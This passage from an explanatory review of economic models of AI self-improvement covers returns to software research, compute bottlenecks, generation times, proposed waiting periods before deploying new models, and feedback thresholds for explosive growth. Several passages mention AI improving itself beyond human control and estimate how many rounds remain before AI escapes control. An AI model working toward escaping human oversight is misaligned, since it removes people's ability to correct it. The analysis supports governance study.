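Only the range for language models lies entirely above one, and that result depends on using paper counts to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure, based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of 130 percent a year and staff at 85 percent. With two thirds of the weight on computing, research effort grew by 115 percent a year. Dividing the 110 percent growth in software efficiency by this figure gives an estimate of 0.96 for r.

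Neither measure includes everything that contributed. For example, the "residual connections" used in language models came largely from computer vision, and AI companies often build on academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would raise r. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Eth and Davidson think these could double r, and that entirely new abilities could double it again, so their best guess is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more and more chips for experiments. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent if the number of chips stays fixed.

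### How soon the pace could rise tenfold

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each time better software doubles the efficiency of training, the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The calculation starts from the current pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. After eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

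The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else, such as chips or data, runs short. Its result also depends on λ and β separately, even when their ratio doesn't change. The first row below is Chan and colleagues' calculation, and the other rows use the same formula and first doubling.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
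|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 94% | 66 months |

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although economists usually expect researchers to get in each other's way. We can't tell from the data whether λ is really this high, because research effort and technology have both grown fairly steadily. Erdil and colleagues find that, for the same reason, 67 years of American productivity data provide only about as much information as three years would for estimating λ and β separately. We therefore know less about how fast an acceleration would be than about whether r exceeds one.

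Chan and colleagues may also overestimate the time, since they begin at today's pace and leave out the initial boost from millions of AI researchers. On the other hand, r would have to stay high while software improved about 360-fold, and it must eventually fall because any fixed set of chips has a best possible software. Eth and Davidson expect plenty of room for improvement. By their estimate, a human brain performs around 10^24 calculations between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI systems of early 2025 took nearly 100 times as many to train.

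### When people still do part of the research

The models discussed so far assume that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period in which people still do some of it. It applies the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones to AI research, with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips to run AI researchers.

Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, so in this model it equals the automated share f. Efficiency is the research output that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. If AI learns to find faults in training runs, which only people could do before, capability rises. If it later finds twice as many faults with the same chips, efficiency doubles.

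The basic idea production function has only one measure of research effort, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means some number of first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In a model that treats research tasks separately, even a million copies of an AI can't do a task that a single copy can't.

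The table shows how much research gets done for different amounts of machine labour and automation. The human staff counts as one unit of labour and produces one unit of research on its own. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is one half, as in earlier examples.

| Machine labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
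| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last row gives the limits set by the tasks left to people, as in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones. The amount of machine labour sets a second limit. With ten units, research never exceeds 11, the total labour of people and machines. Once research reaches that limit, automating more tasks only divides the same machine labour among more tasks, and some people go back to tasks that AI can already do.

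In the long run, research therefore grows only as fast as the slower-growing of these two limits. When the total research done so far doubles, AI becomes more efficient, so the same chips do the work of more researchers. Tadepalli's "efficiency returns" are the number of times this machine workforce doubles. People are also left with a smaller share of the tasks, which raises the limit set by human work. The "capability returns" are the number of times that limit doubles.

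If both numbers are above one, each doubling of research leads to more than enough extra effort to pay for the next, and progress accelerates. If the efficiency returns are below one, there are too few machine researchers to keep up as ideas get harder to find. If the capability returns are below one, people's tasks become the weak link. Growth in the past gives an estimate of each:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

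capability returns = shrinkage of the human share / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

In this model, each doubling of technology removes the same fraction of the tasks people still have, so they never lose their last one. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the capability returns exceed one if each doubling of research removes more than 24 percent of the remaining human tasks. If efficiency also keeps up, each halving of the human share takes less time than the one before. These halvings result from the research itself, whereas an earlier example assumed them.

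### From the length of tasks to the human share

Nobody outside the AI companies has a list of all the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how the human share shrinks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days counting only from 2023.

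Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Among tasks that METR timed people doing, the share of working time spent on tasks above a given length fell by about 60 percent each time that length doubled. So each time the horizon doubles, about 60 percent of the work that people still do passes to AI.

A doubling every 131 days means the horizon grows at a continuous rate of 193 percent a year. Only about 46 percent of this growth came from better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Better software alone therefore makes the horizon grow at a continuous rate of 89 percent a year and the human share shrink at a continuous rate of 116 percent, which means the human share falls by more than two thirds in a year.

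Research effort, measured by staff at the leading companies, grew by 86 percent a year. Multiplying that by 1 − σ gives 34 percent, and dividing 116 by 34 gives capability returns of about 3.4, or 3.45 in Tadepalli's more exact calculation. Each doubling of research removes about 60 percent of the remaining human tasks, more than the 24 percent needed.

The figure for long tasks is uncertain because it comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the calculation includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon removes only 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead of 0.61 lowers them by about as much. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5.

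METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. This makes AI look more capable than it is, but it biases the estimated growth rate only if the gap between tests and real work is changing. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, which would raise the capability returns to about 5.

### Efficiency is the closer call

To measure efficiency, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Half the weight goes to the computing needed to run AI models, because that determines how many AI researchers the chips can run at once. The last column shows the efficiency returns each estimate would give on its own.

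| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open models that answer science questions | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on their size | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The average gives efficiency returns of 1.07, or 1.26 without the last row. The four estimates cover different periods, and the most heavily weighted one comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half.

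To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Progress keeps accelerating in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, only efficiency falls short; in 7 percent, only capability does; and in the remaining 7 percent, both do. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, since efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 percent of simulations.

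Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24 percent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

Acceleration can also be very slow. Once machines do most of the research, efficiency returns of 1.07 and a λ of one make each doubling of efficiency take about 96 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes nine months, which is Tadepalli's estimate of the current pace, progress needs about 15 years to become ten times as fast. That is much longer than the 17 months of Chan and colleagues, although both cases count as self-sustaining acceleration.

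The model could also underestimate how much AI would speed up progress if it became better than the best people at choosing what to research. Tadepalli counts this only as higher efficiency on that task, whereas the AI Futures Project treats better research taste as a main cause of acceleration.

### Experiments need chips too

In Tadepalli's model, the only use of chips is to run AI researchers. Real AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) therefore models research as combining labour, human or artificial, with computing power for experiments. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how far careful thought can make up for a lack of experiments.

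| Elasticity between labour and experiments | Condition for acceleration with fixed chips | Result for language models (r = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Above one | r is above one | Accelerates |
| Exactly one | r times labour's weight is above one | 0.6, so it fades |
| Below one | Ideas get easier to find over time | Fades |

The middle row uses Ho and Whitfill's estimate that computing accounts for two thirds of research spending, so labour has a weight of one third. All of their central estimates of r fall below one when divided by three. In the last row, the fixed supply of experiments limits research however many AIs there are. Progress could then accelerate only if β were below zero, in which case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

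Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and for each 1 percent fall in its relative price, the companies used about 2.6 percent more of it per employee. An elasticity of 2.6 would make labour a good substitute for experiments.

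The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest training run grows fourfold, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically no different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

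Neither version is convincing. If the simple one were right, accounting for the size of training runs wouldn't have changed the answer, but it did. The simple estimate also falls from 2.6 to 0.9, just below the critical value of one, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. The second version has a worse problem with its data. Companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The data also include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

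One of Eth and Davidson's replies to the objection is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher could run experiments of that size. This helps only if useful experiments grow in size more slowly than the largest models. If companies use the same efficiency gains to train more advanced models, a full-size experiment still takes up as large a share of the chips as before.

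Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Running experiments at a thousandth of full size lets a company run a thousand times as many, but in Whitfill and Wu's model this is a one-time gain that leaves the condition for acceleration unchanged. To sustain acceleration, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. AI could also catch errors before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. These methods make a complete standstill less likely, but nobody has measured how much they would help.

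### Gains that appear only in large models

Holding the number of chips fixed could also slow progress because some algorithms are useful only in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when it uses little. If companies had stopped adding chips years ago, researchers might never have noticed some of the best ideas or had any use for them.

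Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the results to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that their analysis accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. Everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9 percent a year over 11 years, which is the source of the very low figure in the last row of Tadepalli's efficiency estimates.

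So r may be lower with fixed chips than it was in the past, when researchers kept moving to larger models and finding easy improvements there. But 9 percent a year is probably too pessimistic for AI research with today's chips. An innovation that works only in large models would still work if the stock of chips stopped growing now, because today's models are already large. Companies would lose the gains from moving to even larger scales, and the data don't show how many good ideas remain at the current scale.

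Ho and Whitfill argue that we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of past data. AI companies could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. They could also test whether algorithms that work in small models keep their advantage in large ones, and measure how much progress comes from better training data. The most useful tests would need as much computing power as the largest training runs, so only a few companies could run them.

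## The time each round of AI improvement takes

The idea production function treats every improvement as taking effect as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a better training method doesn't help AI research until a company has trained a model with it and started using that model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) works out how this delay changes the equations' predictions.

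A round starts when a new AI model begins to help with research, and ends when a better model that it helped to build takes over. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. People use part of that time to choose ideas, write code and interpret results. The rest is computing time, when experiments and training runs occupy the chips. The length of a round and the improvement it brings together give the doubling time:

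doubling time = length of round / log₂(improvement per round)

where an improvement of 2 means that capability doubles. A two-month round that doubles capability gives a doubling time of two months, and one that quadruples it gives a doubling time of one month.

### From human speed to machine speed

Suppose each round of AI improvement doubles capability and takes six months, with four months of human work and two of computing. AI then takes over the human work, but the computing still takes two months.

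| Human time removed | Human time left | Computing time | Round length and doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months | 4 times |
| 50% | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months | 8 times |
| 90% | 0.4 months | 2 months | 2.4 months | 32 times |
| 100% | 0 | 2 months | 2 months | 64 times |

Removing people entirely makes each round of AI improvement three times as fast, and cutting the time they take by 90 percent already makes it 2.5 times as fast. The arithmetic is the same as for two research tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one half, where computing is the task that limits the speed.

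Ord expects an intelligence explosion to follow a similar path. At first, human research sets a steady doubling time. As machines take over, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once there is no human time left to remove, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, AI approaches the best that is achievable and progress levels off. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar view of the machine-speed stage. It argues that if models could fully improve themselves, available computing power would set the pace almost entirely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*.

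The next table shows the middle of this path if human time halves every round. The last column shows what would happen if computing time halved as well.

| Round | Length if only human time halves | Length if computing time halves too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 4 | 2.5 months | 3 weeks |
| 10 | 2 months | 9 hours |
| All ten | 28 months | 12 months |

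If the computing time for each round keeps halving, infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months and growth is hyperbolic. If computing time stays at two months per round, progress settles at six doublings a year. In both cases the first few doublings take less and less time, so early measurements would not clearly show which path AI was on.

Ord proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold. Rounds must shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and the improvements must add up to more than any fixed limit. Rounds lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a month and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit. Rounds that keep halving, as in the last column of the table, shrink fast enough.

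Capability can't become infinite in a finite time, as it does in hyperbolic growth, unless rounds keep getting shorter. Suppose every round takes two months, but the first multiplies capability by 2, the next by 4, then 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time falls from two months to two days by the sixth round, yet capability is still finite at every date. So growth isn't necessarily hyperbolic just because doubling times are shrinking. The distinction matters little in such an extreme case, since capability would have grown about 9 billion billion times within a year, and some physical limit would surely have stopped it. The length of rounds matters more if each one multiplies capability by roughly the same amount, because the minimum length then determines how fast AI can progress.

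Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long each round of AI improvement takes. He also warns that steady growth at machine speed could be dangerous. If AI research became ten times as fast and never accelerated again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

### A shortest round and a best possible AI

The length of a round depends on what is being improved. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to develop. Improving pretraining, the long initial training run that produces a new model, takes months. An AI agent can take just seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

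Redesigning only the scaffold allows very short rounds because it avoids the months needed for training. But it leaves the model inside unchanged, and the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If each redesign brings half the gain of the one before, as in the earlier example of Good's machines, the total gain has a fixed limit. With rounds of a few seconds, the agent would get nearly all of that gain within a minute. Ord argues that the gains would run out in something like this way but doesn't measure how soon.

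The second limit is on how good AI can become. Even the best possible software can do only so much on a given set of chips, and the available data may not teach every skill. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after AI has taken over AI research. If efficiency doubles every two months, software would reach that limit in 3 to 9 years. If it doubles every six months, that would take 10 to 27 years.

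The standard growth equations include neither a minimum round length nor a ceiling on progress. Improvements compound continuously, so a round can be arbitrarily short. Diminishing returns make progress harder by the same proportion at every level, which can slow it indefinitely but never stop it. Davidson's takeoff model includes a ceiling but no minimum round length.

### Whether training time can shrink

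A company can use more efficient training to build a more capable model, or to build an equally capable one in less time. In the example, a fully automated round takes two months. If training fills that time and the company uses one round's doubling of efficiency to halve it, the company gives up two months of progress. Every later round then takes one month, so the company catches up after two more rounds and is ahead from then on. It therefore has a strong incentive to shorten its training runs for as long as it can. This works only if the company can still spread the smaller job across all its chips.

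Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, uses this trade-off to estimate how much retraining would slow an acceleration. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before software research becomes twice as fast. With retraining, it must double six times, because one doubling is used to halve the training time. Acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios, such as when one doubling would otherwise be enough and retraining raises the number to two.

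This estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If AI took over research suddenly, the first runs would still be long. According to the note, a typical run in 2025 took about three months. The table shows how many months software efficiency takes to reach infinity in Forethought's simple simulations, which start just after AI has taken over the research.

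| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Training time causes only part of this slowdown. In the simulations with retraining, software research gets only half the chips, which by itself would make it about half as fast at first. That could explain most of the difference between the first two columns. The simulations also set no minimum on training time, so their progress reaches infinity where Ord would expect it to settle into steady doublings.

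Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, need no new pretraining run. Forethought thinks large gains of this kind could allow very fast progress even while training runs stay long. Ord's doubts about scaffolds apply here too, because a company can improve an existing model only so far before it needs a new one.

### What a required wait does

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legal "speed limits" to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

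If all research stopped during the wait, a 60-day wait would lengthen the fully automated round in the example from two months to four, the same as when people still did half of their original work. No round could be shorter than 60 days, so by Ord's proof, capability could not reach infinity at a finite date. But the rule still allows up to six rounds a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait, and it doesn't limit how much AI improves in each round.

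Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates the total delay from a 14-day wait per round of AI improvement. If AI is six rounds away from escaping human control, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits and considers this delay far too short.

During a 60-day wait before a new model can be used, research would still continue with the previous model. If the new model would do the research twice as fast, 60 days of work with the old one achieves as much as 30 days with the new one, so the wait delays progress by only 30 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. Eli Lifland (2026) reports similar estimates from the project itself in *Reacting to Dario’s “We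 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Milestone | Source | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rounds, with no research during the waits | Häggström's method | 84 days | 360 days (60-day wait) |
| AI does all AI research | Lifland | 2 weeks | 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
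| Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |

A fixed wait matters more as progress speeds up. If AI doubles in efficiency every nine months, a model that is 60 days newer is only about 16 percent more efficient, so researchers lose little by using the older one. With a doubling every two months, the newer model is twice as efficient, and with one every 20 days it is eight times as efficient. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from growing out of control. The comparison fits because the wait hardly slows today's research but would slow much faster progress considerably more.

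A delay in training has a different effect from a delay in using a new model for research. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better software.

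The effect of a wait also depends on its exact rules. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If a wait applied only to large jumps between models, a company could avoid it by taking many small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up. Under this rule, a company could keep training a model during its wait but could use it only for safety testing.

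## Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek: feedback between software, chips and the economy

AI can speed up its own progress by helping to design better chips and by making the economy richer, which pays for more chips. Models with a fixed stock of chips leave out both effects. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues put them into one model and derive a single condition for growth to become explosive. With their estimates, growth becomes explosive if AI takes over just 13 percent of the work that people do today. This figure assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one, so no task can become a weak link.

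The automated share, f, starts at zero here because it is measured only over the tasks that people were still doing at that point. Machines may already do most of the tasks that existed in 1950, but those don't count toward the 13 percent.

### One technology that improves itself

Suppose AI does a share f of software research and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is one, a 1 percent larger AI workforce raises research effort by f percent, which eventually makes software f × r percent more efficient. The same chips can then run an AI workforce f × r percent larger, which raises research effort again.

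If f × r is above one, each round adds more than the one before, and growth is hyperbolic. When r is 2, this happens once AI does more than half of the research, but when r is 1, it doesn't happen even if AI does all of it.

### Two technologies that help each other

AlphaChip, a Google program that arranges the components of a computer chip, is an early example of AI software improving chips. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the program treats the layout as a game, placing one component at a time on an empty grid and receiving a score for the finished layout. After practising on parts of older chips, it produces layouts in hours that would take engineers weeks or months. Since 2020, Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in every generation of the chips that run its AI models, and the program has done more of the layout each time.

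AI now helps with stages of chip design other than layout. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took nine months to design a chip called Jalapeño, and OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work. Designing such a chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware. But Broadcom also saves time by reusing parts of earlier designs, so we can't tell how much time AI saved.

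The size of the AI workforce depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so the growth rates of the two add together. Suppose AI does 60 percent of software research, with an r of 1, and 10 percent of chip research, with an r of 5. Multiplying each share by its r gives the software loop a strength of 0.6 and the chip loop a strength of 0.5. Either loop would fade on its own, but together they have a strength of 1.1, so progress accelerates.

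Two technologies can cause explosive growth by improving each other, even if neither improves itself. If each doubling of software efficiency leads to two doublings of chip performance, and each doubling of chip performance leads to 0.6 doublings of software efficiency, then each doubling of software efficiency leads to another 1.2 doublings. Davidson and colleagues extend this reasoning to many sectors, where research in each can make research in the others more productive.

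### Output that pays for more machines

In the model's economic feedback loop, the whole economy reinvests income from better products in computing infrastructure. OpenAI describes a small version of this loop, in which the company's better products bring in revenue that it reinvests in the same way.

Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 percent. If AI does a share f of the work of producing goods and services, labour in production rises by f percent. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so output rises by 0.6 × f percent. AI also does some of the research that raises general productivity, which has an r of 0.32, and this adds 0.32 × f percent. The extra output then pays for more buildings and equipment, which raise output again. Including these later rounds divides both gains by 0.6, so AI's work in production adds f percent to output and its work in general research adds 0.53 × f percent.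 Spending on chips rises in proportion to output.

Adding these gains to those from software and chip research gives the condition for explosive growth:

f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / labour's share + f_Y > 1

S stands for software, H for hardware (chips), A for general productivity and Y for the production of goods and services. Growth explodes if a 1 percent increase in the AI workforce eventually causes that workforce to grow by more than another 1 percent.

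| Work that AI takes over | Weight | Contribution at 13.3% automation |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Chip research | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| General productivity research | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Production of goods and services | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Total | 7.53 | 1.00 |

If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every kind of work, the threshold is 1 / 7.53, or 13.3 percent. The same weights give the threshold when AI takes over tasks in only some kinds.

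| Where AI takes over tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research | 20% |
| General research and production | 65% |
| Software research | 100%, which only just reaches the threshold |

The 65 percent row matches the condition of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in whose model machines don't benefit from separate progress in software and chips. Those two kinds of progress therefore account for the whole drop from 65 to 13 percent, and most of it comes from chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues say that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in producing final goods. By the weights above, it has five times the effect of automating a task in production and a little over nine times the effect of automating one in general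 research.

The value of 5 for r in chips comes from the history of Moore's law, so the low threshold depends on that trend continuing. If r for chips fell to 2, the threshold everywhere would rise to 22 percent. If chips reached a physical limit and stopped improving, it would be 39 percent.

Raising r for software from 1 to 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, lowers the threshold for the economy as a whole only from 13 to 12 percent. But it lowers the threshold for software alone from 100 to 53 percent.

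### Fast growth below the threshold

Below the threshold, feedback multiplies growth from outside the loops by 1 / (1 − feedback), where feedback is the left side of the condition. The last column shows long-run output growth if the number of workers and researchers grows 1 percent a year.

| Automation everywhere | Feedback | Multiplier | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1.5% |
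| 5% | 0.38 | 1.6 | 2.3% |
| 8% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.75 | 4.1 | 5.6% |
| 12% | 0.90 | 10.4 | 14% |

Davidson and colleagues report that long-run growth doubles at 8 percent automation. The rounded inputs used here put the doubling at about 7 percent.

In their simulation, 10 percent automation makes output double every year, far faster than the long-run rate of 5.6 percent in the table. The difference comes from the starting assumptions about software growth and investment. Software efficiency has recently about tripled each year, a continuous growth rate of 110 percent. If growing research budgets could sustain that pace without help from AI, a multiplier of 4.1 would make the AI workforce grow at a continuous rate of about 446 percent a year. Output would grow at about 15 percent of that rate, or 68 percent a year, which is almost exactly one doubling a year.

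Investment adds to growth at first because the stock of AI chips is still small compared with the economy. If the stock is worth 2 percent of a year's output, spending another 2 percent on chips doubles it in a year. The same spending the next year increases the stock by only 50 percent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, but that pace can't continue unless spending keeps rising or chips improve faster.

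A yearly doubling of output is therefore a poor forecast for 10 percent automation. In the calculation above, chip performance per dollar would have to improve about ninefold every year, but historically it has doubled about every two years. And if research budgets stopped growing so fast, growth would eventually fall back toward 5.6 percent.

### How soon growth could explode

The simulations give dates for three cases above the threshold. In these models a singularity means the date at which output would become infinite.

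| Automation | Feedback | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | about 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | about 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 years |

In at least one version of the paper, the figure notes and the main text give the first two dates in opposite orders. The 16-year figure must go with 15 percent automation, because more automation can only make the date earlier in this model.

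The software case is the fastest of the three even though its feedback is weaker than in the 20 percent case. Software starts out growing much faster than chips, and it also responds more quickly to extra research. For a single technology with λ at one, the time to infinity is

1 / (β × (feedback − 1) × starting growth rate)

Suppose software and chips each have a feedback of 1.25. If AI does all software research, β is 0.8, and with a starting growth rate of 110 percent, the model reaches infinity in 4.5 years. If AI does a quarter of chip research, β is 0.2, and with a starting growth rate of 35 percent, it takes 57 years. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity.

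According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Korinek said in September 2026 that fully automating AI research could lead to a singularity "within as little as three years". The abstract of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's paper gives six years, which already assumes some automation in the rest of the economy. A small change in the starting growth rate or in r could explain this difference, so neither number is precise.

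### If the remaining human tasks are weak links

The low thresholds depend heavily on σ being one. Suppose instead that σ is one half and AI has just taken over 13.3 percent of tasks everywhere, doing each as well as people did. At first, a 1 percent larger AI workforce raises effective labour by 0.13 percent, and feedback is at the threshold of one. Once the AI workforce is ten times as large, another 1 percent raises effective labour by only 0.015 percent, and feedback falls to 0.11. At the recent pace of software and chip growth, the AI workforce would grow tenfold in about a year, so feedback could reach the threshold and be far below it a year later.

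Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that AI could offset them by taking over new tasks fast enough. How fast depends on the limit that human tasks put on effective labour, in both research and production. As in the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, that limit grows by m / (1 − σ) percent a year when the human share of tasks shrinks by m percent a year.

To sustain growth with the same automation everywhere, effective labour must grow at least 13.3 percent as fast as the AI workforce. This gives

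m > 0.133 × (1 − σ) × growth of the AI workforce

The table shows what share of the remaining human tasks AI must take over each time its workforce doubles.

| Where AI takes over tasks | With σ = ½ | With σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Software and chip research | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| Software research | 29% | 38% |

If the AI workforce grows tenfold a year, it doubles 3.3 times. Taking over 4.5 percent of the remaining tasks per doubling then requires the human share of tasks to shrink by about 14 percent in that year. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimate that it shrank by 1.7 percent a year after 1950. For growth to explode, the annual pace of automation must also keep rising, because each doubling of the AI workforce then takes less time than the last.

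If the human share shrinks at a constant rate, growth is steady. For example, if the share shrinks by 2 percent a year and σ is one half, effective labour grows by 4 percent a year and output by about 6 percent.

If AI never takes over some tasks, output has a limit. The next table gives that limit as a multiple of output without AI, assuming people move to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks AI takes over | With σ = 1 | Limit with σ = ½ |
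|---|---|---|
| 15% everywhere | infinite in about 16 years | 1.6 times |
| 20% everywhere | infinite in about 9 years | 2.0 times |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | infinite in about 6 years | 1.2 times |
| 50% everywhere | infinite | 8.4 times |
| 97% everywhere | infinite | 47,000 times |

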